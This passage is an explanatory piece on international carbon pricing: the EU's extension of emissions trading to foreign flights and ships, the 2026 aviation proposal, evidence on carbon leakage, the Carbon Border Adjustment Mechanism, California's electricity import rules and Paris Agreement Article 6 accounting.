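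A global rule also depends on one agency reaching agreement, so a determined group of states can delay action for the whole sector. European environment ministers anticipated this problem in 2001, when they recalled an agreement that the EU should act on aviation itself if ICAO had not done so by 2002. The EU later introduced its own charge on flights and ships.

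## What happened when the EU charged foreign airlines for whole flights?

Before ICAO agreed on CORSIA in 2016, the EU had tried to charge for international flights on its own and had largely given up. Directive 2008/101/EC brought aviation into the EU Emissions Trading System (EU ETS) from January 2012. Under this system, emitters must hand in an allowance for each ton they emit. The EU limits the total number of allowances, and companies can buy and sell them.

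The directive covered the full length of every flight that took off from or landed at an EU airport, whatever the airline's nationality. An airline flying from San Francisco to London owed allowances for its emissions over the United States, Canada and the Atlantic as well as over Britain. Airlines owed nothing for flights that only crossed EU airspace.

Airlines got most of their allowances for free, and governments auctioned 15 percent. The Court of Justice of the European Union's *Air Transport Association of America and Others* (2011) sets out the penalties. An airline that handed in too few allowances had to pay €100 for each missing ton and still make up the shortfall the following year. As a last resort, the European Commission could ban it from operating in the EU.

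Other governments had objected before the directive existed. In 2007 ICAO's assembly urged states not to apply emissions trading to another country's airlines without that country's agreement, but the European members formally reserved the right to do so. The directive also risked double counting, because if the United States had copied it, both sides would have charged for every transatlantic flight in full. To address this, the directive let the Commission exempt incoming flights from countries that had their own measures.

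### The airlines' lawsuit

A US airline association and three of its members (American, Continental and United) challenged the directive in a British court. Only the Court of Justice can declare an EU law invalid, so the British judges referred the questions to it. On December 21, 2011, eleven days before the charge took effect, it upheld the directive in case C-366/10. Its main argument has four steps:

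1. An aircraft at an EU airport is on EU territory, so the EU has full jurisdiction over it there.
2. The EU may allow a business to operate on its territory only if the business meets certain environmental conditions.
3. One of those conditions can be handing in allowances for the whole flight, including the part outside the EU.
4. An airline becomes subject to the condition only if it chooses to fly to or from the EU.

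On this view, the EU was regulating an aircraft on the ground in Paris and using the length of its flight only to work out what the airline owed, so it had not claimed authority over the high seas or another country's airspace. The judges compared this to competition law, which can apply to conduct abroad, and to oil spills from ships outside a country's waters that pollute its coast.

The airlines also argued that the charge was a fuel tax, which an air transport agreement between the EU and the United States prohibits. The court disagreed because the directive set no fixed amount per ton of fuel. An airline's cost depended on how many free allowances it had and on the market price of any others it needed. An airline with spare allowances could even make a profit.

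The legal distinction between a tax and a market price is probably the weakest part of the judgment. An airline that emits one more ton must either buy another allowance or give up the chance to sell one, so the extra ton costs it the market price either way. Free allowances reduce the airline's total bill but don't make additional fuel any cheaper to burn. The distinction may still be legally sound, but the economic difference is small.

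The court did not decide whether the directive complied with the Chicago Convention, the 1944 treaty that governs international aviation, because the treaty binds every EU member state but not the EU itself. It did consider general principles of international law, such as each state's sovereignty over its airspace, but looked only for obvious errors in how the EU had applied them. The ruling therefore settled whether the directive was valid in EU law, but it did not oblige other governments to accept it.

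A broader objection is that the reasoning has no clear limit. If a landing in London allows the EU to count emissions over Canada, it might also allow the EU to count the emissions from building the aircraft. The court's comparison with pollution that crosses borders does little to set one, because a ton of CO2 warms Europe wherever it is released. A defender could reply that the flight begins or ends in the EU, while the factory's emissions have a weaker connection to the EU. A similar dispute would arise if a country counted the compute a company used abroad to train a model it sells in that country.

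### The backlash and the retreat of 2012

In February 2012 more than 20 countries, including China, India, Russia and the United States, signed a declaration in Moscow that listed possible countermeasures. The countries could forbid their airlines to take part in the EU scheme, file a complaint with ICAO, reopen air traffic agreements with EU countries or impose extra charges on European airlines.

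China forbade its airlines to join the scheme without government approval. Airbus's parent company said Beijing was also holding up aircraft orders worth billions of dollars. In November 2012, President Obama signed a law that allowed the transportation secretary to prohibit US airlines from complying.

By then the EU had backed down. Earlier that month the Commission had proposed to "stop the clock" by charging only for flights within Europe while ICAO worked on a global measure. According to *European Commission Proposes to Extend EU ETS to International Flights Beyond Europe*, by the law firm Beveridge & Diamond, the EU presented this as support for the ICAO talks. In *EU Aviation between Crisis and Climate Policy*, Brazzola (2026) attributes the proposal mainly to pressure from China and the United States. Both explanations are plausible, since the talks gave the EU a way to retreat without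 admitting the directive was unlawful.

The EU had won in court less than a year earlier, but the judgment gave it little protection against this kind of pressure. An airline that followed the directive could now be breaking the law at home. The EU could have fined airlines that refused to comply or banned them from European airports, but their home countries could have done the same to Lufthansa or Air France. A European aircraft manufacturer with no obligations under the scheme also stood to lose far more in threatened orders than the allowances were worth to the EU.

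In 2013 the Commission proposed a smaller charge, covering only the part of each flight in European airspace, which would have answered the complaint about charging for emissions over other countries. EU lawmakers instead kept the exemption for long-haul flights and later extended it several times. According to GreenAir News, the exemption now runs until December 31, 2026, so the EU has gone 14 years without using a power that its highest court upheld.

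ICAO agreed on a global scheme four years after the EU retreated. The threat of a European charge may have sped up those talks, although it's impossible to know what ICAO would have done without it.

### The 2026 proposal

EU lawmakers renewed the exemption in 2023 with conditions. The EU ETS would probably expand to flights leaving Europe if CORSIA was not in line with the Paris Agreement's goals by mid-2026, or if it covered less than 70 percent of international aviation emissions, according to Euronews (2026). The Commission concluded that CORSIA had met neither requirement.

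The European Commission's *Proposal for a Directive of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026) was published on July 17, 2026. For 2027 and 2028, it would keep the current coverage, which is flights within the European Economic Area (the EU plus Norway, Iceland and Liechtenstein) and departures to Britain and Switzerland. From 2029 to 2032, it would add departures to other airports within 5,000 km of Frankfurt.

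Airlines would owe nothing for flights arriving from these added airports. But the proposal would charge business jets in both directions, according to the European Commission's *Questions and answers on the EU Emissions Trading System (EU ETS) review* (2026). The 5,000 km limit wouldn't apply to business jets, according to American Action Forum's *U.S.-EU Aviation Carbon Price Battle Ahead*. The operator of a private jet flying from New York to Paris could therefore owe allowances, while an airline running a scheduled flight on the same route would not.

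The 5,000 km is the distance between Frankfurt and the destination, wherever the flight starts. An airline would pay for a flight of about 6,100 km from Lisbon to Dubai, because Dubai is only about 4,800 km from Frankfurt. It would pay nothing for a flight of about 4,800 km from Dublin to Boston, because Boston is nearly 5,900 km from Frankfurt. *EU-ETS* (2026), an analysis by the law firm Clyde & Co, notes that the draft doesn't specify how to measure the distance, though it is probably the shortest path over the earth's surface.

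Small airlines are also exempt, as are flights to the poorest countries and small island states. A foreign airport inside the circle would stay exempt if flights there from the European Economic Area emitted less than 15,000 tons a year in total.

The Commission says it chose the distance because these routes carry the greatest risk of "hub leakage". If the EU charged for the full length of every departing flight, passengers going from Paris to Bangkok could avoid most of the charge on a nonstop flight by changing planes in Istanbul or Dubai, because the EU would count only the first flight. Brazzola gives a more political reason, which is that the circle leaves out the United States and China, where a wider charge would do the most diplomatic damage. The two reasons are compatible, but the first doesn't explain why the proposal leaves out long nonstop flights altogether.

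Some of the added routes are also subject to CORSIA, so airlines could deduct what they spend on offsets. Suppose an airline emits 100,000 tons on such a route and has to offset 15 percent, or 15,000 tons. At €15 per offset, that costs €225,000. If allowances cost €75 each, the same money would buy 3,000 of them, so the airline would hand in 97,000 instead of 100,000. Its total cost would be €7.5 million, the same as without CORSIA.

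These prices are realistic. Brazzola puts offsets for CORSIA at $10 to $22 per ton and EU allowances at €66 to €93. The draft refers only to "the ratio between" the two average prices, so it is unclear which to divide by which. Dividing the wrong way would let the airline in this example deduct 75,000 tons, so lawmakers will presumably have to clarify the formula.

The Commission would review the arrangement in 2032. If CORSIA had become strong enough by then and its members accounted for more than 70 percent of international aviation emissions, the charge's coverage would shrink back to roughly what it is now. If not, the Commission might propose charging for all departing flights.

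The EU would charge for emissions from the new routes, but the Commission doesn't want to count them toward the EU's target under the Paris Agreement yet. That target does include emissions from the flights that the EU ETS covers today.

### Opposition from both sides

On the day of the proposal, ICAO (2026) said that a unilateral expansion would undermine CORSIA, the only global measure of its kind, and lead to duplicate rules. The deduction removes most of the double cost, but airlines would still have to comply with two systems on the same routes. It is harder to judge whether the plan would weaken CORSIA, because other governments could take it as a reason to leave, or they could strengthen the scheme so that the EU withdraws its charge in 2032.

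Airlines have also kept making their legal argument since the judgment. Willie Walsh, the head of IATA, called for a "non-extraterritorial approach", according to Voyages d'Affaires' *EU*. Before the proposal came out, the industry alliance Destination 2050 warned that charging for flights beyond Europe would probably provoke a stronger backlash than in 2012. The events of 2012 make that warning credible, though the alliance's members have an interest in giving it.

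Beveridge & Diamond expects countries inside the circle to object as well. The Gulf states have particular reason to, because the rule could hurt airlines that carry long-distance passengers through hubs such as Dubai and Doha. An airline would owe no allowances for a nonstop flight from Paris to Bangkok, because Bangkok is about 9,000 km from Frankfurt and so outside the circle. If a passenger changed planes in Doha, the airline would owe allowances for the flight from Paris to Doha. If that flight emitted 0.4 tons per passenger and an allowance cost €75, the charge would be €30 per passenger. All airlines on the Paris–Doha route would pay the same rate regardless of nationality, but Gulf airlines depend on such routes more than their European competitors do. Leaving out the United States and China may therefore move the conflict to the Gulf instead of preventing it.

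In *What the 2026 ETS review means for transport*, the campaign group Transport & Environment accepts the proposal as a pragmatic first step but wants the charge to cover all departing flights from 2028. It estimates that the proposed rule would cover about 59 percent of emissions from flights departing from Europe. According to Brazzola, the EU ETS now covers about 64 million tons of aviation emissions, and charging for all departures would add about 80 million. If the two estimates are comparable, the proposal would add about 20 million tons, a quarter of what charging for all departures would add.

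EU governments may be the more immediate obstacle. Before the proposal, a group of member states defended the current division in a paper published by the Council of the European Union. Under that division, the EU ETS covers flights inside Europe and CORSIA covers the rest. Several airlines also now oppose a wider EU charge they once supported. Brazzola reports that easyJet and Ryanair turned against it after the war in Iran roughly doubled fuel prices.

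The member states and the European Parliament must both approve the proposal, and the EU institutions aim to agree in early 2027, after the current exemption has expired. Airlines hand in allowances the year after they emit, so a late agreement could still exempt 2027 flights. Without an agreement, the directive's original coverage would return.

### Half of each voyage for ships

The EU took a different approach when it added shipping to the EU ETS in 2024. A shipping company owes allowances for all emissions on voyages between EU ports but for only half of those on voyages to or from a port outside the EU. If a container ship emits 5,000 tons on its way from Shanghai to Rotterdam, the EU charges for 2,500 and leaves China free to charge for the rest.

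This depends on the same legal reasoning as the original flight rule, because the 2,500 tons include emissions on the high seas and near the coasts of other countries. But two countries can both use the half-voyage rule without counting any emissions twice. The table compares the rules for a return trip by air or sea that emits 200 tons each way.

| Rule | Tons the EU counts | Total if the other country uses the same rule |
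|---|---|---|
| Arrivals and departures at full length (flights, 2008 directive) | 400 | 800 |
| Departures only, at full length (airline flights within the 2026 circle) | 200 | 400 |
| Half of each trip (ships) | 200 | 400 |
| Only the part in EU airspace or waters | Depends on the route | Less than 400 if the route crosses the high seas or a third country |

The EU hasn't had to suspend the ship charge, and the Commission now wants to extend it to smaller vessels. Splitting each voyage's emissions may have made the charge easier for other countries to accept, but the comparison with aviation doesn't prove it, because the ship charge was also phased in, with companies owing allowances for only part of their covered emissions in the first two years. The US threats against the IMO's proposed fee also show that a charge can meet fierce resistance even when it applies equally to ships of every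 flag.

The Commission also plans to offer "ETS as a service", in which the EU would run a carbon price on the other half of each voyage for a country outside the EU and give that country the revenue. The offer would also cover flights, with the partner country receiving the revenue for half of the aviation activity between it and Europe. This could make a European charge more attractive to poorer countries without their own carbon market. It would do less to satisfy governments that object to the EU pricing any emissions outside its territory.

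Like other rules based on routes, the half-voyage rule gives companies a reason to add stops just outside the EU. To prevent this, the EU keeps a list of nearby ports where container ships mainly transfer cargo to other ships, and a stop there doesn't start a new voyage. The first list named Tanger Med in Morocco and East Port Said in Egypt.

European ports could still lose business to ports farther away, so the 2026 proposal would give the largest container ships a concession until 2035. When one of these ships arrived from outside the EU, its owner could reduce the allowances owed for that voyage by the share of unloaded containers that another ship would carry out of the EU. If a quarter of the containers unloaded in Rotterdam were going on to Britain by sea, the owner would hand in a quarter fewer allowances. The charge for these ships would therefore depend on the cargo's destination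 as well as the ship's route.

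## How much do emissions move abroad when only some countries cap them?

The EU's list of nearby transfer ports is meant to prevent carbon leakage, a rise in emissions outside a group of countries caused by climate policy inside it. Economists calculate the leakage rate by dividing the rise in emissions outside the group by the cut inside. If a carbon price leads European steel mills to emit 100 million tons less and mills elsewhere to emit 25 million tons more, the leakage rate is 25 percent, and world emissions fall by 75 million tons. A rate above 100 percent would mean that the policy raises world emissions. The rate is negative if emissions outside the group fall too.

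Both changes are measured against what would have happened without the policy, which nobody can observe. If emissions outside the group rise by 300 million tons after it adopts a carbon price, but would have risen by 275 million tons anyway, only 25 million tons are leakage.

### Strong and weak leakage

Leakage caused by climate policy is often called strong leakage. Weak leakage is the emissions embodied in imports from countries without caps, whatever the reason for the trade. If a British builder buys Chinese steel because wages are lower in China, the emissions from making it are weak leakage but not strong leakage. Consumption-based accounts can measure only weak leakage, because they record what people bought but not why they bought it.

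Weak leakage grew quickly after 1990. In *Growth in Emission Transfers Via International Trade from 1990 to 2008*, Peters, Minx and colleagues (2011) used data on 113 countries and 57 industries. They found that net emission transfers from developing to developed countries rose from 0.4 billion tons of CO2 in 1990 to 1.6 billion in 2008, which exceeded the cuts under the Kyoto Protocol. Over the same period, emissions from producing traded goods and services rose from 20 to 26 percent of the world total.

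Cheap labor and falling trade costs probably explain much more of that growth than carbon prices do. If climate policy had caused all of it, the leakage rate would have been above 100 percent. But Climate Action's *International trade could cancel out carbon cuts* points out that net transfers to the United States grew as well as those to the EU, and only the EU had a climate policy. Most of the growth also came before 2008, when the Kyoto targets took effect.

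### How a carbon price changes emissions elsewhere

*Carbon leakage in emissions trading systems* (Chen, Di Gregorio and Paavola, 2026) reviews 64 studies and sorts the causes of leakage into several channels. The best known is competitiveness. At a carbon price of €75 per ton of CO2, a mill that emits two tons of CO2 per ton of steel faces up to €150 in extra costs for each ton it makes, so some customers switch to foreign suppliers. Existing mills rarely move, but companies can build new ones abroad, and the same is probably true of data centers.

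Emissions can also move abroad through fuel prices. When countries with a cap burn less coal and oil, world prices fall and other countries buy more. This can happen even if no factory moves and no customer changes supplier. Chen and colleagues cite a model by Daubanes and colleagues that put leakage from the US electricity sector at 42 percent. Power stations had switched from coal to gas, while US coal exports and world gas production had grown. Counting those effects could raise the rate above 100 percent.

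The spread of clean technology counteracts carbon leakage. If a European carbon price pays for the development of a cheaper low-carbon furnace, mills in India may install it too, and emissions fall in both places. Misch and Wingender (2021), in *Revisiting Carbon Leakage*, note that this effect is very hard to measure and doubt that governments should count on it.

Carbon prices also change people's incomes and therefore what they buy, which raises emissions abroad in some models and lowers them in others. Emissions can also leak within a country if a scheme covers only large plants and production moves to small ones.

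### What the simulations predict

Most estimates come from simulating the world economy with and without a climate policy and comparing emissions in the two runs. Economists usually do this with a general equilibrium model, in which prices in all markets adjust to each other.

The results depend heavily on the Armington elasticity, which measures how easily buyers switch between domestic and foreign versions of a product. If domestic steel becomes 10 percent more expensive relative to foreign steel, the ratio of domestic to foreign steel purchases falls by about 17 percent with an elasticity of 2 and by more than half with an elasticity of 8.

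*Would Border Carbon Adjustments prevent carbon leakage and heavy industry competitiveness losses?* (Branger and Quirion, 2013) combined 310 estimates of the leakage rate from 25 modeling studies. The leakage rate is the increase in emissions abroad as a percentage of the cut made by the countries that cap emissions. In simulations where those countries did not charge for the carbon in their imports, most estimates were between 5 and 25 percent, with an average of 14 percent. In simulations where they did, the average was 6 percent. With all other assumptions held equal, the import charges lowered the leakage rate by 6 percentage points.

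Chen and colleagues found a much higher average leakage rate of 27 percent across 25 modeling studies, with estimates from −8 to 90 percent. Part of the difference may come from the mix of models. General equilibrium models gave rates about 17 percentage points lower than other models, many of which covered only energy or a few heavy industries.

The estimated leakage rate also falls as a scheme grows, by about 5 percentage points when it covers another 10 percent of world emissions. In one model that Chen and colleagues cite, leakage through the competitiveness channel dropped from 28 to 3 percent when China joined the EU's efforts, because heavy industry then had far fewer places to go.

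### What happened to trade under Kyoto and the EU ETS

The Kyoto Protocol provided a real test because only some countries had targets. *Kyoto and Carbon Leakage* (Aichele and Felbermayr, 2011) calculated the carbon embodied in trade between 40 countries in 12 industries from 1995 to 2007. It examined how trade between each pair of countries changed when one of them took on a Kyoto target. Countries that join a climate treaty may differ from those that don't, so the analysis controlled for anything that affected all of a country's trade in a given year.

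A country with an emissions target imported about 8 percent more embodied carbon from countries without one than it would have otherwise, and those imports were about 3 percent more carbon-intensive. The effect appeared in at least five industries, including basic metals and paper, but not in textiles or wood products. According to Misch and Wingender, Aichele and Felbermayr estimated the leakage rate at around 40 percent in a later version of the study.

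Felbermayr (2018) found that the Kyoto Protocol reduced its members' territorial emissions but had no effect on their consumption-based emissions. If the effect on consumption-based emissions was zero, net imports of carbon rose by as much as domestic emissions fell, a leakage rate of about 100 percent. But consumption-based emissions may have fallen by too little for the method to detect.

These results are controversial. A Kyoto target applied to a whole country, so its effect is hard to separate from other changes in that country's economy. Critics also say it is unclear how the treaty would have caused the leakage. China's exports grew rapidly after it joined the World Trade Organization in 2001, which makes the treaty's effect even harder to isolate.

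Studies of the EU ETS can compare industries and companies with different carbon costs, and most have found little leakage through trade. Naegele and Zaklan (2017), in *Does the EU ETS Cause Carbon Leakage in European Manufacturing?*, combined trade data with the scheme's records, tried four measures of how strict the scheme was, and found no evidence of leakage. When Chen and colleagues pooled 13 estimates from three studies of trade, the average effect was close to zero and not statistically significant.

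*Searching for Carbon Leaks in Multinational Companies*, by Dechezleprêtre, Gennaioli and colleagues, tracked multinational companies' emissions by region from 2007 to 2014. Such companies might be expected to shift emissions most easily because they already have plants abroad, but according to Chen and colleagues, the paper found no significant shift out of the EU.

The evidence on investment is less reassuring. In four studies, Chen and colleagues found that companies under emissions trading clearly tended to invest more elsewhere. French and German firms did so mainly in industries that trade a lot or can move easily. Companies in China's regional pilot schemes did so even though the carbon price averaged only about $5 per ton. These studies often count new subsidiaries instead of emissions, so they can't give a leakage rate. *Environmental policy and investment location* (D'Arcangelo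 and Galeotti, 2025) estimates how carbon prices affect where firms locate production capacity. Chen and colleagues report that an earlier version found leakage in polluting industries but only a small effect overall.

### Using energy prices instead

Misch and Wingender studied energy prices in 38 countries and 21 industries from 2005 to 2015, because carbon prices were low for most of that period and energy prices vary much more. When an industry's energy price rose by 10 percent, its emissions fell by about 5.2 percent and the carbon embodied in its exports fell by 3.2 percent. The carbon in imports barely changed.

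They converted these effects into a leakage rate for each country. Germany's industries emitted about 456 million tons a year, and its trade contained 154 million tons in exports and 217 million in imports. A 10 percent rise in energy prices would therefore have these effects:

- German emissions fall by 23.8 million tons.
- The carbon in exports falls by 4.9 million tons.
- The carbon in imports rises by 0.3 million tons.

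If foreign buyers still want the same goods, producers abroad have to make what Germany no longer exports. Emissions abroad then rise by 4.9 + 0.3 = 5.2 million tons, and the leakage rate is 5.2 / 23.8, or 22 percent.

The average leakage rate across countries was 25 percent, but it was only 7 percent for the United States, which trades less relative to its size. The rate was 15 percent for 14 EU countries and Britain as a group, lower than for most of them individually, because emissions that shift from Germany to France don't count as leakage from the group. The method ignores the effect of cheaper fuel on other countries' emissions, so these figures may be too low.

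A more recent OECD working paper, *How different climate policies affect carbon leakage through trade*, covers manufacturing in 49 countries from 2000 to 2020. The median leakage rate was about 3 percent, but the average was 14 percent because small open economies and industries such as basic metals had much higher rates. Carbon taxes and emissions trading increased the volume and carbon intensity of imports, while support for clean technology tended to make imports cleaner.

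### Why little leakage in the past may not mean little in the future

The studies partly disagree because they measure different things. A trade study can find almost no change in imports even when the leakage rate is high. If a weak carbon price cuts domestic emissions by 1 million tons and raises emissions abroad by 0.3 million tons, the leakage rate is 30 percent, but a change that small is easy to miss in a continent's trade data. Trade studies also miss most of the effect of cheaper fuel, which many simulations include.

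Free allowances are probably the main reason for caution. The EU gave them to industries at risk of leakage, and Chen and colleagues note that most studies cover years when the allowances were generous. Umweltbundesamt's *Factsheet Klimaallianzen* (2026), from Germany's environment agency, says that low carbon prices and such protective measures can explain the limited evidence of leakage.

The protection that free allowances give depends on how the government distributes them. Suppose a mill emits two tons of CO2 per ton of steel, and an allowance costs €75. If the mill gets a fixed number of free allowances, the carbon cost of making another ton of steel is still €150, as with the airlines. If it instead gets 1.6 free allowances for each ton of steel it makes, that cost falls to €30, so it has much less reason to produce elsewhere. It still saves €75 for each ton of CO2 it avoids by making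 steel with lower emissions.

The disadvantage of giving allowances away for free is that steel stays cheap, so builders have less reason to cut back on it. Governments also give up the revenue from selling the allowances.

The EU began reducing free allowances further in 2021. *Cutting Free Allocation Cuts Emissions* (Willemaers, 2025) found that plants responded by emitting less, but its data covered only plants in the EU ETS, so it couldn't show whether emissions moved abroad.

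### The EU's charge on imports

The EU is replacing free allowances with the Carbon Border Adjustment Mechanism (CBAM), which makes importers pay for the emissions from producing certain goods. According to Frontier Economics (2026), the charge will rise gradually from 2026 to 2034 as free allowances are phased out.

CBAM has applied since January 1, 2026, to cement, iron and steel, aluminum, fertilizers, electricity and hydrogen. Importers that bring in less than 50 tons of covered goods a year are exempt, but the exemption doesn't cover electricity or hydrogen, according to AfricaBusiness.com's *CBAM Documentation for African Exporters* (2026).

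An importer has to hand in one certificate for each ton of emissions, with deductions for free allowances and for carbon prices paid abroad. Suppose a company imports 1,000 tons of steel whose production emitted 2,000 tons of CO2. If a European mill would have received free allowances for 1,400 of those tons, the importer owes 600 certificates, which would cost €45,000 at €75 each. If the foreign mill had paid €9,000 under a carbon price at home, and the EU credited the full amount, the importer would owe 480 certificates, or €36,000.

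The second deduction prevents two governments from both charging the full price for the same ton. It also gives exporting countries a reason to introduce their own carbon price, since they would then keep money that would otherwise go to the EU. In November 2026 the EU set detailed rules for this deduction and included Turkey's emissions trading system, according to *EU sets rules for deducting third-country carbon costs under CBAM* (Haas, 2026).

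We can't learn much from the first year about whether CBAM works, because importers haven't paid anything yet. Certificates for 2026 imports go on sale on February 1, 2027, and importers must hand them in by September 30 (Silva 2026, *European Commission outlines CBAM certificate purchase and surrender timetable*). The charge also starts small, while European producers still have most of their free allowances.

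The EU was still working out CBAM's rules during the year. Guidance for the companies that verify foreign plants' emissions came out in August, and those companies could not apply for access to the CBAM registry until September, according to The Brussels Times' *EU prepares for stricter carbon checks on imports with new guidance* (2026). On December 1, EU governments and the European Parliament reached a provisional deal to strengthen CBAM, according to the Council of the EU's *Carbon border adjustment mechanism* (2026).

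Even a complete CBAM would leave some leakage, because it can't stop other countries from burning fuel that Europe no longer buys. It also doesn't refund the carbon price on European exports, as *Carbon tariffs, emissions leakage, and production relocation* notes, so a European mill selling steel in Egypt may compete with mills that pay nothing for their emissions. This could be a serious gap, since Misch and Wingender found that leakage came mostly through lost exports. However, their results for western Europe alone suggest that higher energy prices increased imports there too. In July 2025 the European Commission announced plans to deal with export leakage.

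### California's electricity imports and resource shuffling

California's emissions trading system has covered imported electricity since it began in 2013. Companies that bring in power from other states must hand in allowances for the emissions from generating it, just as power plants in California do.

Without such a rule, the state could lower its emissions by closing its own gas plants and importing power. Chen and colleagues cite an estimate of 45 percent leakage under California's system, from a model by Caron and colleagues. That estimate assumed no restrictions on imported electricity. When the model included the import rule and assumed that companies couldn't evade it, estimated leakage fell to 9 percent.

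Companies can evade the rule through resource shuffling, which means sending existing clean power to California and dirtier power to other customers. Suppose a neighboring state has a coal plant and a hydroelectric dam, and each generates 1 terawatt-hour a year. The coal plant emits 1 million tons of CO2. At first, California buys the coal power and local customers buy the hydropower. Then the two groups swap contracts:

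| | Power sold to California | Power sold locally | Emissions California counts | Actual emissions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the swap | Coal | Hydro | 1 million tons | 1 million tons |
| After the swap | Hydro | Coal | 0 | 1 million tons |

The importer no longer needs any allowances, although both plants run as before. Electricity is especially easy to shuffle because power from all plants mixes in the same grid, and only the contracts show who bought which plant's output.

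California prohibits resource shuffling, but the ban is hard to enforce. Regulators have to show that a company changed suppliers to avoid the carbon cost, and companies change suppliers for many other reasons, such as an expired contract or a coal plant that has become too expensive to run. The state therefore allows some ordinary transactions that could also move emissions to other customers' accounts.

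A simpler solution would be to assign the same emission rate to all imported power. Companies would then gain nothing by swapping contracts, but an out-of-state company would get no credit for replacing a coal plant with a wind farm. California uses a standard rate of about 0.43 tons per megawatt-hour, close to the emissions of a gas plant, only when the importer can't identify the source. This gives owners of clean plants a reason to prove where their power comes from. Coal plants emit about 1 ton per megawatt-hour, so their owners would benefit from selling through a market where buyers can't identify the source.

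The EU's Carbon Border Adjustment Mechanism (CBAM) can undercount emissions from imported goods because importers can use either a plant's verified emissions or a default value. If the default were 2 tons of CO2 per ton of steel, importers would use verified data for a mill that emits 1 ton and the default for a mill that emits 3. For one ton of steel from each mill, the EU would count 3 tons of CO2 instead of the actual 4. A higher default would reduce this undercounting, but it would also penalize small exporters that can't afford verification.

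Default values don't prevent shuffling, because a country can still send its cleanest goods to Europe. *A guide to the EU CBAM* (Neder, 2026), written for the think tank Sandbag, estimates that the charge on Chinese goods will reach €1,385 million a year by 2034 if they have average Chinese emissions, but €303 million if China sends its cleanest products. China could do this with flat steel, because the exports to the EU covered by CBAM are only 0.8 percent of Chinese production. A single large low-carbon plant could supply nearly all of them.

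Whether this helps the climate depends on why the plant is built. If a Chinese company builds it to avoid the European charge, and it replaces a dirtier mill, world emissions fall. If the company would have built it anyway and only changes where it sells the steel, emissions stay the same, even though the importer pays the same charge in both cases.

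## How does the Paris Agreement stop two countries claiming the same emission cut?

Under Article 6 of the Paris Agreement, one country can pay for an emission cut in another and count it toward its own climate target.

This creates a problem for territorial accounting, because the cut also appears in the seller's inventory. Suppose country A would emit 110 million tons of CO2 in a year. Country B pays A to replace coal plants with solar farms, so A emits 100 million tons instead. A's inventory shows the lower figure automatically. B emits 80 million tons and subtracts the 10 million it paid for, so it reports 70 million. Together, the two countries would report 170 million tons after emitting 180 million.

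Article 6 requires "robust accounting" to avoid such double counting, as the law firm Paul Hastings notes in *COP30 delivers minimal progress for carbon markets amid low expectations*. The method is the corresponding adjustment, a pair of bookkeeping entries in which the seller adds the cut back to its account and the buyer subtracts it:

| Million tons of CO2 | Inventory | Adjustment | Figure compared with the target |
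|---|---|---|---|
| Country A (seller) | 100 | +10 | 110 |
| Country B (buyer) | 80 | −10 | 70 |
| Total | 180 | 0 | 180 |

A's figure is the same as if it had never made the cut, so A earns money but makes no progress toward its target. Selling can therefore be a mistake. If A's target is 105 million tons, it would have met the target by keeping the cut, but after selling it, A has to cut another 5 million tons.

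Each country leaves its inventory unchanged and makes its entry in a separate account, called an emissions balance, which it compares with its target. This approach resembles the 1996 bilateral agreement option for traded electricity.

Matching entries don't prove that anyone cut emissions, though. Suppose A would have emitted 100 million tons anyway and has a loose target of 130 million. It could sell B 10 million tons of cuts that never happened, and its adjusted figure of 110 million would still be well below its target. B would then emit 80 million tons instead of cutting to 70 million at home. The accounts would balance at 180 million tons, but the two countries would have emitted 10 million more than without the deal.

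### From authorization to review

Countries agreed on detailed rules in Glasgow in 2021 and added to them in Baku in 2024. UNFCCC's *Guidance on cooperative approaches referred to in Article 6, paragraph 2* (2021) contains the Glasgow rules. To take part, a country must belong to the Paris Agreement, maintain a climate target, have submitted its latest inventory, and have a way to authorize and track the cuts. A sale then goes through six steps:

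1. The seller's government authorizes the cuts and specifies what buyers may use them for. Around this time, each country also submits an initial report that puts its target into numbers and explains how it will make adjustments.
2. The seller transfers the cuts to another country. This "first transfer" triggers the seller's adjustment.
3. The seller adds the tons to its emissions balance for the year in which the cut took place. The buyer subtracts them for the year in which it uses them.
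4. Each country records these events in a registry, where every unit has an identifier that shows its origin, year and sector. The secretariat provides an international registry for countries without their own.
5. Both countries send their data to a UN database by April 15 of the following year. Every two years, they also include their emissions balances in a broader climate report.
6. The secretariat compares the two countries' figures, and a team of experts reviews whether their reports follow the guidance.

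The two adjustments don't have to fall in the same year. If A makes a cut in 2024 and B uses it in 2028, A's adjustment applies to 2024 and B's to 2028. The adjustments cancel out only over a longer period, so B has to use the cut within the target period in which A made it.

In Baku, countries mainly added detail to the first step. The draft decision published by UNFCCC (2024) requires each authorization to state how long it lasts, which uses it covers, what counts as the first transfer and which rules or methods apply. Climate & Company's *COP29 Comprehensive Article 6 Debrief* (2024) adds that governments can issue it all at once or in stages. They must name the participating entities only "if known", which the think tank considers a setback for transparency.

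### Targets for a single year

Many complications come from the targets. Suppose A has a target only for 2030, the last year of a ten-year period, and sells 10 million tons of cuts in each of the first nine years but none in 2030. If it adjusted its 2030 figure only for that year's sales, the 90 million tons it sold earlier would never count against its target.

The Glasgow guidance offers two solutions. Under the first, averaging, A divides its 90 million tons of sales by ten years and adds 9 million tons to its 2030 figure. Averaging also stops a buyer from saving up cuts for the target year. If B used 50 million tons of cuts in 2030 and none before, it could subtract only 5 million tons.

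Averaging works less well if the buyer, B, has a budget for the whole decade. B would subtract all 90 million tons from its emissions for the decade, while A would add only 9 million to its emissions in its target year. A's emissions in the other nine years wouldn't affect whether it met its target.

The other solution is for A to draw up an emissions path for the whole period and adjust its figure every year. It would then add 10 million tons in each of the first nine years and nothing in 2030. Countries with multi-year targets also have to apply their adjustments cumulatively at the end, but the guidance doesn't require this for single-year targets. That looks like a loophole, although a general rule that adjustments must be representative of a country's progress may close it. Countries plan to review the guidance from 2028 to 2030 and consider a single method from 2031.

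### Targets not measured in tons

Some countries have targets in units other than emissions, such as terawatt-hours of renewable electricity. The seller then subtracts what it sells, and a buyer with the same kind of target adds it, which is the reverse of the adjustment for emissions. If A has to generate 50 terawatt-hours of solar power, generates 52 and sells 5, its adjusted total is 47 and it misses its target.

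If the countries need the figure in tons, the result depends on which power stations the solar farms replaced. Five terawatt-hours of solar power avoid about 5 million tons of CO2 if they replace coal, but only about 2 million if they replace gas. The guidance requires countries to justify the conversion and handle uncertainty conservatively, but doesn't set the conversion factor.

A target can also be a list of policies without any numbers. The seller then estimates emissions in the parts of its economy that the sale and the policies affect, and adds the tons it sold. This produces an emissions balance, but the target sets no maximum for it, so selling more cuts doesn't make the target harder to meet.

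The seller has to make an adjustment even if its target doesn't cover the cut. For example, a country with a target only for power stations still has to add the tons back when it sells a cut from its forests. Without this rule, governments would have a reason to leave sectors out of their targets so they could sell cuts from them without an adjustment.

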